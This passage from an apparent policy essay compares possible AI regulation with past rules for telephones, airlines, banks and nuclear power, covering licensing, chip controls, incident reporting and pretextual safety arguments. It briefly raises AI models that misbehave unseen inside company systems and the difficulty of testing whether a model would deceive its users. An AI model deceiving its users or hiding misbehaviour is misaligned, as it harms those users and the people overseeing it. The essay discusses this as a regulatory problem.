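|---|---|---|
| Few firms | One dominant telephone company and 10 to 16 main airlines, but about 14,000 banks | A handful of frontier developers, mainly in the US and China |
| A permit or scarce input that officials controlled | Bank charters, airline routes, uranium | Export controls on advanced chips, but no federal license to train a model |
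| Accidents outsiders could see | Plane crashes and bank failures, but not Hanford's secret release | Some incidents, often known only because a company disclosed them |
| A government already involved | Airmail contracts, deposit insurance, the wartime bomb project | Public contracts and chip controls |
| A mostly domestic market | Telephones, airlines within the country, bank deposits | No, because customers can use foreign models and download open ones |

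Having few firms made control easier but was not essential. Officials could limit competition among thousands of banks because nobody could take insured deposits without permission. The equivalent for AI would be a license to train the most capable models, along with controls on the chips needed to train them. Chips are easier to track than ideas but harder to track than uranium, because better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a developer needs but cannot remove a bomb's need for uranium.

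Accidents gave governments a reason to act, though not always to limit competition. Bank failures and air crashes are hard to hide, but the public may never learn that a model misbehaved inside a company's own systems. A law requiring companies to report incidents would therefore help legislators judge whether stronger rules are necessary.

The biggest difference between these industries and AI is foreign competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new airline off the route from New York to Chicago without worrying that a foreign one would take the passengers. An American limit on the number of AI developers would not stop foreign companies from developing AI. Rivals can also appear at home, as money-market funds did when banks could not raise the interest rates they paid on deposits. A limit on companies that sell AI services would also have to cover companies that give away open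 models, or customers could switch to those models.

Existing firms often wanted the limits as well. AT&T asked for regulation, the main airlines gained protection from newcomers, and banks paid less for deposits. Their support made the laws easier to pass and harder to repeal.

### How to recognize a pretext

In the Carterfone case, AT&T used a real safety concern to justify a much broader rule than the concern required. It banned outside devices without checking whether they did harm, while approving similar equipment of its own. Technical standards could have protected the network just as well. An argument for limiting competition deserves more suspicion when it has these features, whether or not the people making it are sincere.

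The same reasoning can help judge AI rules. A law that let only companies with more than $10 billion in revenue train the most capable models would resemble AT&T's ban, because it would select companies by size, regardless of how careful they were. A law that admitted any developer whose models passed a public test would be closer to the FCC's registration system. A ban on open models would need a separate justification, for example that a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

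The comparison also has limits. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision as requiring proof that a device does harm or probably will, not just that it might. That standard is sensible for an answering machine, since a telephone company can disconnect it and repair the line. But a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs $10 trillion is an expected loss of $100 billion, and waiting until harm was probable would be reckless. If possible harm is enough, though, an established company can use that standard against any newcomer, because nobody can prove that a new system is perfectly safe.

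An independent test is the best way out of this difficulty, but such a test is harder to design for AI. An engineer can measure the voltage a telephone sends down a line, but nobody has an equally reliable way to find out whether a model would deceive its users if it had the chance. This strengthens the sincere case for having few developers, but also makes a pretext harder to expose.

### What AI writers borrow from these industries

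People in AI safety who compare AI with these industries often have safety regulation in mind rather than limits on competition. Amodei and Hendrycks, for example, both want rules for AI like those for aviation. On this view, the model for AI is the FAA rather than the Civil Aeronautics Board. The airlines' history supports that choice, since flying continued to get safer after Congress abolished the Board and kept the FAA.

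Safety regulation is more likely to work when the people who could be hurt also monitor the company. Rose noted that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to penalize an unsafe airline. Savers with insured deposits have little reason to monitor their bank, and bank supervisors did not prevent the failures of the 1980s. An AI company's customers likewise have little reason to monitor it when the harm from its model falls mainly on other people. Supervisors would have to do more of the monitoring themselves and would need the power to stop a release, much as the NRC can close a reactor.

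Other writers do want to change the structure of the AI industry. Narechania and Sitaraman favor utility-style duties for cloud companies, similar to those that came with AT&T's monopoly, but these duties would not make AI models safer.

Being first also brought no decisive advantage in airlines, banking or nuclear power. An airline that spent an extra month on maintenance lost a month's revenue from the planes involved, whereas some AI developers believe that a few months could permanently decide who leads the industry. The figures on accidents and bank failures are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave when they think they are in that kind of race. The closest parallel is the atomic bomb. The United States ended private competition at home within a year of the war's end but could not reach an agreement with the Soviet Union.
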